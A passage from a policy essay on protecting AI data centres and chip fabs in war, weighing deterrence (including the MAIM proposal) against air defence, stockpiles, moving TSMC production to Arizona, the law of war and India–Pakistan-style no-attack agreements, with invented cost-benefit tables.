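Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would risk carrying out the threat. A 2018 American nuclear policy document suggested that the United States might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer risking American domination to risking nuclear war, particularly if they weren't sure that superintelligence would bring domination. Most people also regard training an AI model as legitimate business and bombing a data centre as an outrage.

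Mowshowitz adds that states have often failed to act even against obvious dangers. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly judged that nobody would go far enough to stop it. MAIM requires each government to believe that superintelligence is near, and that its rivals believe this too and would fight over it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials grasp the danger, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Attitudes may change, but a threat that depends on that change can't deter a project now.

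Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. They think war would become more likely if a recursion was plainly under way, since the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. A government might therefore hesitate during the years when an attack could still do only limited damage, and then act in a panic.

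The escalation ladder is supposed to prevent this by giving each side chances to back down, but it works only if the lower rungs remain effective. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if developers learned to resist hacking and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on threats to fire missiles. Better computer security, which companies want anyway to keep criminals out, would then leave a frightened government to choose between doing nothing and starting a war.

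### Would fabs become targets?

Barnett and Scher put destroying AI chip supply chains near the top of the ladder, alongside destroying data centres. They also suggest that countries could agree to dismantle some chip production. This would lengthen the breakout time, the time a country needs to secretly advance past the permitted level of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja say that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware "for months or years". MIRI proposes drawing red lines around advanced chipmaking or large concentrations of compute instead of automated research.

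Red lines around fabs would solve much of the visibility problem, since a fab is hard to build quickly or in secret. But if building a new fab crosses the line, a state that wants to enforce it has to threaten the fab.

An attack on a fab would take much longer to slow an AI project than an attack on a data centre. A strike on a training site stops its work the same day, and the owner then needs weeks or months to move it to other chips. If Taiwan's fabs stopped, every existing data centre would keep running, and the West would still have far more compute than China. Barnett and Scher caution that existing chips may be enough for some of the most worrying activities, in which case stopping production would come too late. Over several years, though, losing the fabs would do far more harm than losing a data centre, because fabs would take much longer to replace.

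An invented example shows how timing could change the choice of target. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 20% chance that American AI will lead to domination, which they count as a loss of 500. Attacking either Taiwan's fabs or an American data centre brings an expected punishment of 27, as in the earlier example. Wrecking the fabs would also do China 20 worth of harm, while hitting the data centre would do it no direct harm.

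| When and what China attacks | Fall in the chance of domination | Gain | Self-harm and expected punishment | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years ahead: one data centre | 5 points | 25 | 27 | −2 |
| Years ahead: Taiwan's fabs | 12 points | 60 | 47 | 13 |
| Recursion under way: one data centre | 10 points | 50 | 27 | 23 |
| Recursion under way: Taiwan's fabs | 1 point | 5 | 47 | −42 |

Fabs are a more attractive target than data centres if a government becomes worried early, but less attractive if it panics late. A real attack on either would probably bring a much larger punishment. Hitting Taiwan's fabs would also let China slow American AI without striking American soil, but China's own economy would suffer badly and the United States might join the war anyway.

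SMIC makes Huawei's AI chips on the Chinese mainland, and the American economy could manage without SMIC far more easily than China's could manage without TSMC. The United States would therefore lose few chips by destroying SMIC's fabs, but it would be attacking the territory of a nuclear power. It can already slow those fabs more safely by pressing the Netherlands and Japan to withhold chipmaking machines. MIRI asks why nobody has yet gone beyond export controls to stop a rival's AI. For the United States, part of the answer may be that the controls work fairly well.

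The table's results depend on how much Chinese leaders fear American AI. If they thought domination half as likely, and each attack prevented half as much of it, none of the four attacks would be worthwhile. Attacking the fabs years ahead would be worth −17, and attacking a data centre during a recursion −2. Supporters of MAIM have to persuade governments that a rival's superintelligence would be a mortal threat, because otherwise nobody would risk a war to stop it. If they succeed but fail to establish credible inspections and restraint, they will have given China a new reason to attack Taiwan's fabs. Rendall and colleagues already expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

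## When do other protections work better than deterrence?

A government can make an attack less likely to succeed, or make punishment more likely to follow. In the invented example, an open attack is worth 13 units to the attacker. Raising the chance of retaliation by ten percentage points lowers that value by 5.4. The same increase lowers the value of an attack by only 1.8 for a covert saboteur with a 0.3 chance of exposure, and by 0.9 for a state already at war, which has only 10 units of further punishment to fear. Cutting the chance of success by ten points lowers the value by 10 in all three cases.

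Ten points of protection are therefore worth about twice as much as ten points of punishment against an open attack in peacetime, and about eleven times as much against an enemy at war. Protection may still be the worse choice if it costs too much or arrives too late.

| Protection | Cost | Time to take effect | Attacks it covers | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Low until someone has to carry it out | Days to announce, often years to make believable | Open attacks by states with something to lose | The attacker hides, doubts the threat or expects punishment anyway |
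| Physical and air defence | Modest for guards and barriers, very high for missile defence | Months, or years for underground sites | Drones, missiles and intruders | The attacker sends more weapons than the defences can stop |
| Spare capacity and stockpiles | Low for data and minerals, billions of dollars a year for an idle fab | Days for data, months or years for the rest | Every kind, and accidents too | Stocks run out, or the attacker hits the spare as well |
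| Moving production | Roughly $20 billion for each fab | Four years or more | Invasion, blockade or strikes at the old site | The new site still needs parts or services from the old one |
| Agreements not to attack | Almost nothing | Years of negotiation | Whatever the parties agree to spare | A party cheats, or decides that war matters more |

Defences, spares and new factories also deter by denial, provided the attacker knows about them. An agreement instead works mainly by assuring each side that the other will hold back too.

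### Shooting down cheap drones

Shooting down a drone can be worth the money even when the interceptor costs far more than the drone, because it protects whatever the drone would have hit. An Iranian Shahed drone costs roughly $20,000 to $50,000. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, more than a hundred times as much as a $35,000 drone. But if the drone has a one in five chance of doing $100 million of damage, shooting it down saves $20 million on average, five times the interceptor's cost.

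The bigger problem is a shortage of interceptors. ABC News reports that the war with Iran drained American stocks of Patriots and left Ukraine short of them. It also quotes an analyst at Eurasia Group, a consultancy, who says Russia has too little air defence to cover such a big country. Guns, jamming and small interceptor drones cost far less, but they can't stop a ballistic missile like the one that wrecked Datagroup's building in October.

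The Gulf states had some of the best air defences in the world, but by Soliman's figures, about one in 18 of the missiles and drones Iran had launched by early May got through. Eighteen drones cost about $630,000, which is little to pay for one hit on a site like the $30 billion Stargate UAE, even if that hit destroys only a small part of it. Defences this good can deter an attacker that has few weapons or must destroy one particular building, but they offer much less protection against a state that has thousands of drones and would settle for any valuable target.

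Air defence also cannot stop an attacker on the ground. CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) describes an attempted arson at a data centre in Vilnius on 18 October, which some in Lithuania claimed Russia had commissioned. The arsonists were probably targeting equipment for the satellite network Starlink. Guards, fences and staff checks are the obvious protection against such attacks, and almost any site can afford them.

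### Keeping something in reserve

Stockpiles work best for materials that are cheap, compact and slow to spoil. The world produces less than a thousand tonnes of gallium a year, so buying a year's output would cost around a billion dollars. Helium is harder to store because the liquid warms up and boils off after about six weeks in a standard shipping container.

Finished chips keep well but lose value as better ones appear. TSMC earned $40.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and 77% of its wafer revenue came from advanced chips, according to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Stockpiling three months' output of advanced chips would therefore cost about $30 billion at TSMC's prices, before packaging and memory. The chips would also sit unused while AI companies were trying to buy more.

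Keeping a fab idle is even more wasteful. TSMC plans to spend $265 billion on 12 fabs and packaging plants in the United States, or about $22 billion each. If machines make up three quarters of that and the owner writes them off over five years, a fab that makes nothing loses more than $3 billion a year. No company would choose to do this, and a government would probably get more by paying for new fabs that run at full capacity somewhere safer.

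An attacker can also use a stockpile's size to estimate how long its attack must last. Taiwan's 11 days of gas might discourage a government that can withstand only a week of pressure, but would hardly discourage one ready for a month.

### Ukraine's copies abroad and Russia's data at home

About a week before Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine's parliament relaxed a rule that required government data to stay in the country. Officials began copying records to foreign clouds just in time. CEOBS cites a Microsoft report that Ukrainian government data centres were among the first targets of Russian cruise missiles.

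Russia's rule that companies keep data at home is reasonable, because foreign governments can't seize or search servers in Moscow and Western technology firms cut off many Russian customers in 2022. But data stored in Russia is within reach of Ukrainian drones. In Heins (2026), *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes*, a former head of Yandex's Ukrainian business estimates that about 80% of Russia's data centres are in and around Moscow.

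Copying data abroad takes days or weeks and costs little, but the owner has to trust the host country. Estonia reduced that problem by opening a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, where the servers are treated much like an embassy building. Few countries friendly to Russia have enough spare data centres for it to do the same. Copying an AI model abroad also protects it only partly, because the model still needs chips to run on.

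After Ukraine's strikes in October 2026, Russia's digital ministry proposed putting some of the country's data centres underground, hiding others from the air and adding drone defences, according to Heins. One regional governor suggested using old open-pit mines. The ministry would sort sites into three tiers. The top tier covers sites whose loss could disrupt key state functions for an hour or more. The middle tier covers important regional or economic systems that could be out for four hours or more, and the lowest covers corporate sites that matter only to their owners.

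On 2 November Vladimir Putin also ordered data centres to reserve 10% of their capacity, which the state can claim at 24 hours' notice (Hyatt 2026, *Putin orders Russian data centers to reserve capacity*). This can help much sooner than digging, but it creates no new capacity. Nearly 90% of Russia's cloud resources were already in use, so the reserve could take almost all the spare capacity that private customers might have moved to after the next attack. It will keep ministries online by leaving less capacity for banks and shops. The reserved servers also sit in the same buildings as the rest, and Ukraine has shown that it will attack a site again. Hyatt reports that drones targeted Yandex's Vladimir data centre five days after the strike that shut it down.

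### Moving the fabs

New fabs outside Taiwan are the most expensive of these protections and take the longest to put in place. TSMC's commitment to Arizona grew from $12 billion in 2020 to $65 billion, then rose by $100 billion each in March 2025 and July 2026. On 4 December 2026 Donald Trump put the total at $365 billion, but TSMC said it was still $265 billion, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) reports 12 planned fabs and packaging plants.

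Only one of TSMC's Arizona fabs makes chips so far. The schedule below draws on GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026), and, for packaging, Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026).

| Arizona site | Latest reported stage | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| First fab | Running | 4 nm since late 2024 |
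| Second fab | Building finished in 2025, machines due in late 2026 | 3 nm in the second half of 2027 |
| Third fab | Machines due from September 2027 | 2 nm and A16 by the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | Site preparation | No firm date |
| Fifth fab | Groundbreaking on 4 December 2026 | No public date |
| First packaging plant | Early construction | Reportedly by 2028 |

(A16 and A14 are the generations after 2 nm.)

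The City of Phoenix says that TSMC's first Arizona fab has yields (the share of chips that come out usable) comparable to those in Taiwan. But TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona* reports that the fab took nearly five years to reach production, against about two for a fab in Taiwan. Later fabs should take less time, though the final stage should not get much shorter. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025) notes that a fab can need up to a year after installing its machines before its production lines are ready.

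Chipmaking in Taiwan will keep advancing in the meantime. TSMC already makes 2 nm chips there and plans to start volume production of its more advanced A14 chips in 2028, perhaps before Arizona makes 2 nm chips in volume. It told investors in July that it was building 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants on the island over the next several years. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reports that in October TSMC planned only five or six abroad. One of the newest projects is a 3 nm fab in Tainan, due to open in 2028 (Evertiq, *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan*, 2026).

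In 2025, when its American plan stood at $165 billion, TSMC expected Arizona to have about 30% of its capacity for 2 nm and newer chips once it had built everything. The extra $100 billion could raise that share, and the new plants in Taiwan could lower it again. *U.S. pressure threatens Taiwan's chip industry* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that Trump predicted 40% to 60% of chip production would be in the United States by the end of his term. In July, Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, responded to a similar claim by saying that the United States was unlikely to match TSMC's capacity in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity*, 2026). TSMC's construction plans make Kung much more likely to be right.

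Packaging could keep the useful share below 30%. If Arizona made 30% of the wafers but could package only 10% of the AI chips, a stoppage in Taiwan would leave American buyers with 10%. TSMC is also still expanding packaging in Taiwan. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes a small city in Chiayi county that is becoming one of the world's largest packaging bases. Arizona would also remain exposed to the loss of ASML equipment, Korean memory or Chinese minerals.

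Even so, the move looks like good insurance for the United States. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to cut its profit margin by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later. At the second quarter's rate of sales, three points is nearly $5 billion a year. McKinsey estimates that losing Taiwan's chips would cost the United States 11% of GDP, which is about $3.5 trillion. If the Arizona plants could prevent a quarter of that loss, they would be worth $5 billion a year as long as the annual chance of a stoppage was above about 0.6%. Most of that benefit would come in the 2030s, however, because in 2027 TSMC will have only one working fab there and no packaging plant of its own.

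### Does Arizona weaken the silicon shield?

Tang Meng Kit, writing in Ketagalan Media in 2026, compares Taiwan with the American South in 1861. The Confederacy grew about three quarters of the world's cotton and held it back, expecting this to force Britain and France to intervene. British mill towns suffered badly, but manufacturers used up their stocks and then bought from Egypt and India. Tang thinks Taiwan faces a slower version of this, losing a little importance with each new fab abroad. He also points to Russia's use of gas against Europe in 2022, which pushed European countries to find other suppliers.

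These cases show that buyers adapt, but both sellers were trying to use their goods as a weapon, whereas Taiwan wants to keep selling. Its customers are moving because they fear what China might do, and Taiwan could not reassure them by being a more reliable supplier.

The contrary view is that moving chip production from Taiwan to Arizona gives China less reason to attack. As long as nearly all of America's AI chips come from Taiwan, China could set back American AI by stopping the fabs there, and McKinney and Harris worry that it might want to capture them.

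Making chips in Arizona makes Taiwan less safe only if chips are a large part of why the United States would fight, losing 70% of the newest ones would give it much less reason to do so than losing nearly all of them, and Chinese leaders would notice the difference. Anyone who thinks it makes Taiwan safer has to assume that China cares a good deal about the fabs themselves or about American AI, and that the United States would defend Taiwan for other reasons.

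The invented example suggests that a small fall in the chance of retaliation could outweigh the deterrent benefit of chip production in Arizona. Suppose 10 of the 100 units that China would gain come from stopping America's chips, and Arizona production removes 30% of those 10. The attack loses 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 of its value. A fall in the chance of retaliation from 50% to under 47% would cancel that loss. If China mostly wants unification, Arizona production can't reduce its motive by much, so the effect on deterrence depends almost entirely on how that production changes American resolve.

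Building fabs in the United States could strengthen American resolve to defend Taiwan in a blockade. A president whose country had two months of chips left would be under great pressure to make Taipei settle, but with a few working fabs at home, the president could hold out longer and keep supplying weapons factories. In a sudden invasion, when Washington must decide within days whether to fight, having one less reason to defend Taiwan probably matters more. Taiwan has reason to worry about that, even though the world would be better off with the extra fabs.

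Tang recommends that Taiwan keep its newest technology at home and ask for something in return for what it moves abroad, and he wants its allies to give clear security commitments. In return for the investments it promised in January 2026, Taiwan received lower tariffs but no promise of defence. People's Daily Online warns that Taiwan's industry risks losing its foundation, and blames the island's governing party. The warning is better evidence of how Beijing hopes to influence Taiwanese voters than of whether it feels freer to attack.

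### When may an army bomb a data centre?

The law of war offers some protection at no cost to the owner. Under Article 52 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, a target is lawful only if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. The United States and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but most lawyers think its basic rules bind every state.

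A data centre that helps an army choose targets can meet the first condition even if most of its customers are civilians. Most governments think a data centre that only earns money for a country at war does not meet it. The United States takes the broader view that objects that sustain an enemy's ability to fight can also qualify. Other governments could use that view to justify attacks on American AI companies.

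The second condition is harder to meet if an army can move its work to another site within minutes, because destroying the building may then gain the attacker almost nothing. Good backups therefore weaken both the legal and the military case for an attack.

Even if a site qualifies as a military target, the attacker must not strike if it expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Deaths and damaged buildings clearly count as harm, but lawyers disagree about indirect effects, such as patients suffering because a hospital has lost its records. CEOBS adds that data centres are often in populated areas and that little is known about the pollution they release when they burn. The attacker must also take practical steps to check the target and limit the harm. If the attacker is unsure whether a normally civilian building has a military use, it must presume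 that the building has none.

Iran said it struck Amazon's sites to find out how they supported enemy forces, but it needed to know that before it fired. Russia's claim that Ukrainian data centres process military intelligence would, if true, help justify striking them, but it would not show that the military advantage outweighed the harm to civilians. Zelensky's statement that Ukraine responds in kind is no legal defence, since the protocol forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Ukraine would have to show that each site met the same tests.

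All three governments attacked despite the law, so the law is a weak barrier on its own. It probably matters most to governments that need the support of law-abiding allies.

### Promising not to attack

Two hostile states could go further and list the sites they will not attack, as India and Pakistan have done since the 1990s. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Pakistan feared that India would bomb its uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. The Indian and Pakistani leaders agreed in principle in 1985, and their governments signed a treaty on 31 December 1988, which came into force in January 1991.

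Each country promises not to undertake, encourage or take part in any action aimed at damaging the other's nuclear installations. The treaty covers reactors, fuel plants, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores of radioactive material. Every 1 January, each side gives the other a list of its sites with their latitudes and longitudes. They have exchanged lists every year since 1992, including in January 2026, less than eight months after four days of missile and drone strikes on each other.

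Neither India nor Pakistan is confirmed to have attacked the other's listed sites, even though they fought in 1999, in Kargil, and again in May 2025. During the 2025 fighting, rumours spread that India had hit a Pakistani nuclear storage site, but India denied it and the International Atomic Energy Agency found no radiation leak.

The treaty may deserve only a little of the credit. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and an attack on a reactor could start a nuclear war or send fallout over the attacker's own people. The treaty also has no inspections or penalties, and each side reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list. Its main benefit may be assurance, because in a crisis each government has one less reason to fear that the other is about to strike its reactors, and so one less reason to strike first.

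A US-China version could cover a few dozen large AI data centres and fabs in each country. It would have to be selective, because CEOBS counts more than 12,000 data centres in 179 countries. Most of the sites are already easy to find, so sharing lists would reveal little. A promise not to damage the sites by any means would also cover cyberattacks. In 2015, a group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed at the United Nations that states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure through cyberattacks in peacetime. That agreement isn't binding and doesn't list specific sites.

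Taiwan would be the hardest part of the agreement. China could not promise the United States that it would spare Taiwanese fabs without accepting that the United States has a legitimate interest in their safety. China might even offer to put the fabs on its own list, as Chinese territory. If the agreement excluded these fabs, it would not protect the most important sites in the supply chain.

Military use of protected data centres is another difficulty. Neither government would spare a data centre that was directing missiles at its forces, and both would be tempted to put such work in protected sites. The parties would need some way to check that this wasn't happening. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a monitoring system that could help, although they designed it to stop dangerous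 AI projects. A coalition led by the United States and China would track AI chips and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips.

Their plan also lets the coalition disrupt a forbidden project if necessary. Combined with a promise not to attack sites that pass inspection, this would give developers a clear choice between a safe, inspected site and a hidden, unprotected one. MAIM offers no such assurance. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Just exchanging lists of sites would be much easier. India and Pakistan did this with very little trust, but even they took six years to get from the first understanding to the first list.

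### Should governments rely mainly on deterrence?

Supporters of deterrence can point out that no other protection will be ready in time. If China attacks Taiwan before about 2030, fabs in Arizona will replace only a small part of the lost chip production, and no stockpile will last until new fabs open. Spare chips also can't make up for the deaths in a war or the trade it would stop. A threat that works prevents all of these losses, including those from kinds of attack that nobody thought to prepare for. Until the alternatives exist, a government that neglected deterrence would risk a loss of trillions of dollars.

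This argument is convincing about an invasion in the next few years. But people could have made the same argument in 2020, and if TSMC had followed it, Arizona would not have even one fab today. The alternatives are slow mainly because work on them starts late. Sea mines, anti-ship missiles and larger gas reserves could also help prevent an invasion or blockade by making it less likely to succeed, without relying on the threat of punishment, and Taiwan can have many of them sooner than new fabs.

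A deterrent threat that holds with 99% certainty each year still has almost a 10% chance of failing within ten years, and when it fails, the victim can only retaliate. Deterrence also requires an attacker that the victim can identify, that has something to lose and that expects to be spared if it holds back. Saboteurs can avoid being identified, and Iran and Russia in 2026 did not meet the other two conditions. A copy of the data or a second supplier protects the victim whoever the attacker is, and also after an earthquake or a factory fire.

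Defenders of deterrence can reply that an attacker who faces no punishment can keep trying, as Russia did with Datagroup despite the company's good backups. Each attack uses up a few weapons to destroy a building, so even a resilient country can lose a long contest if it never punishes the attacker. Spare capacity is also scarcest where it is most needed, since nobody can afford a second TSMC. A government can reasonably put protection first for a data centre or a supply of gallium and treat punishment as a supplement. But it will need to deter an invasion to protect Taiwan's fabs for at least another decade, however quickly it builds elsewhere.
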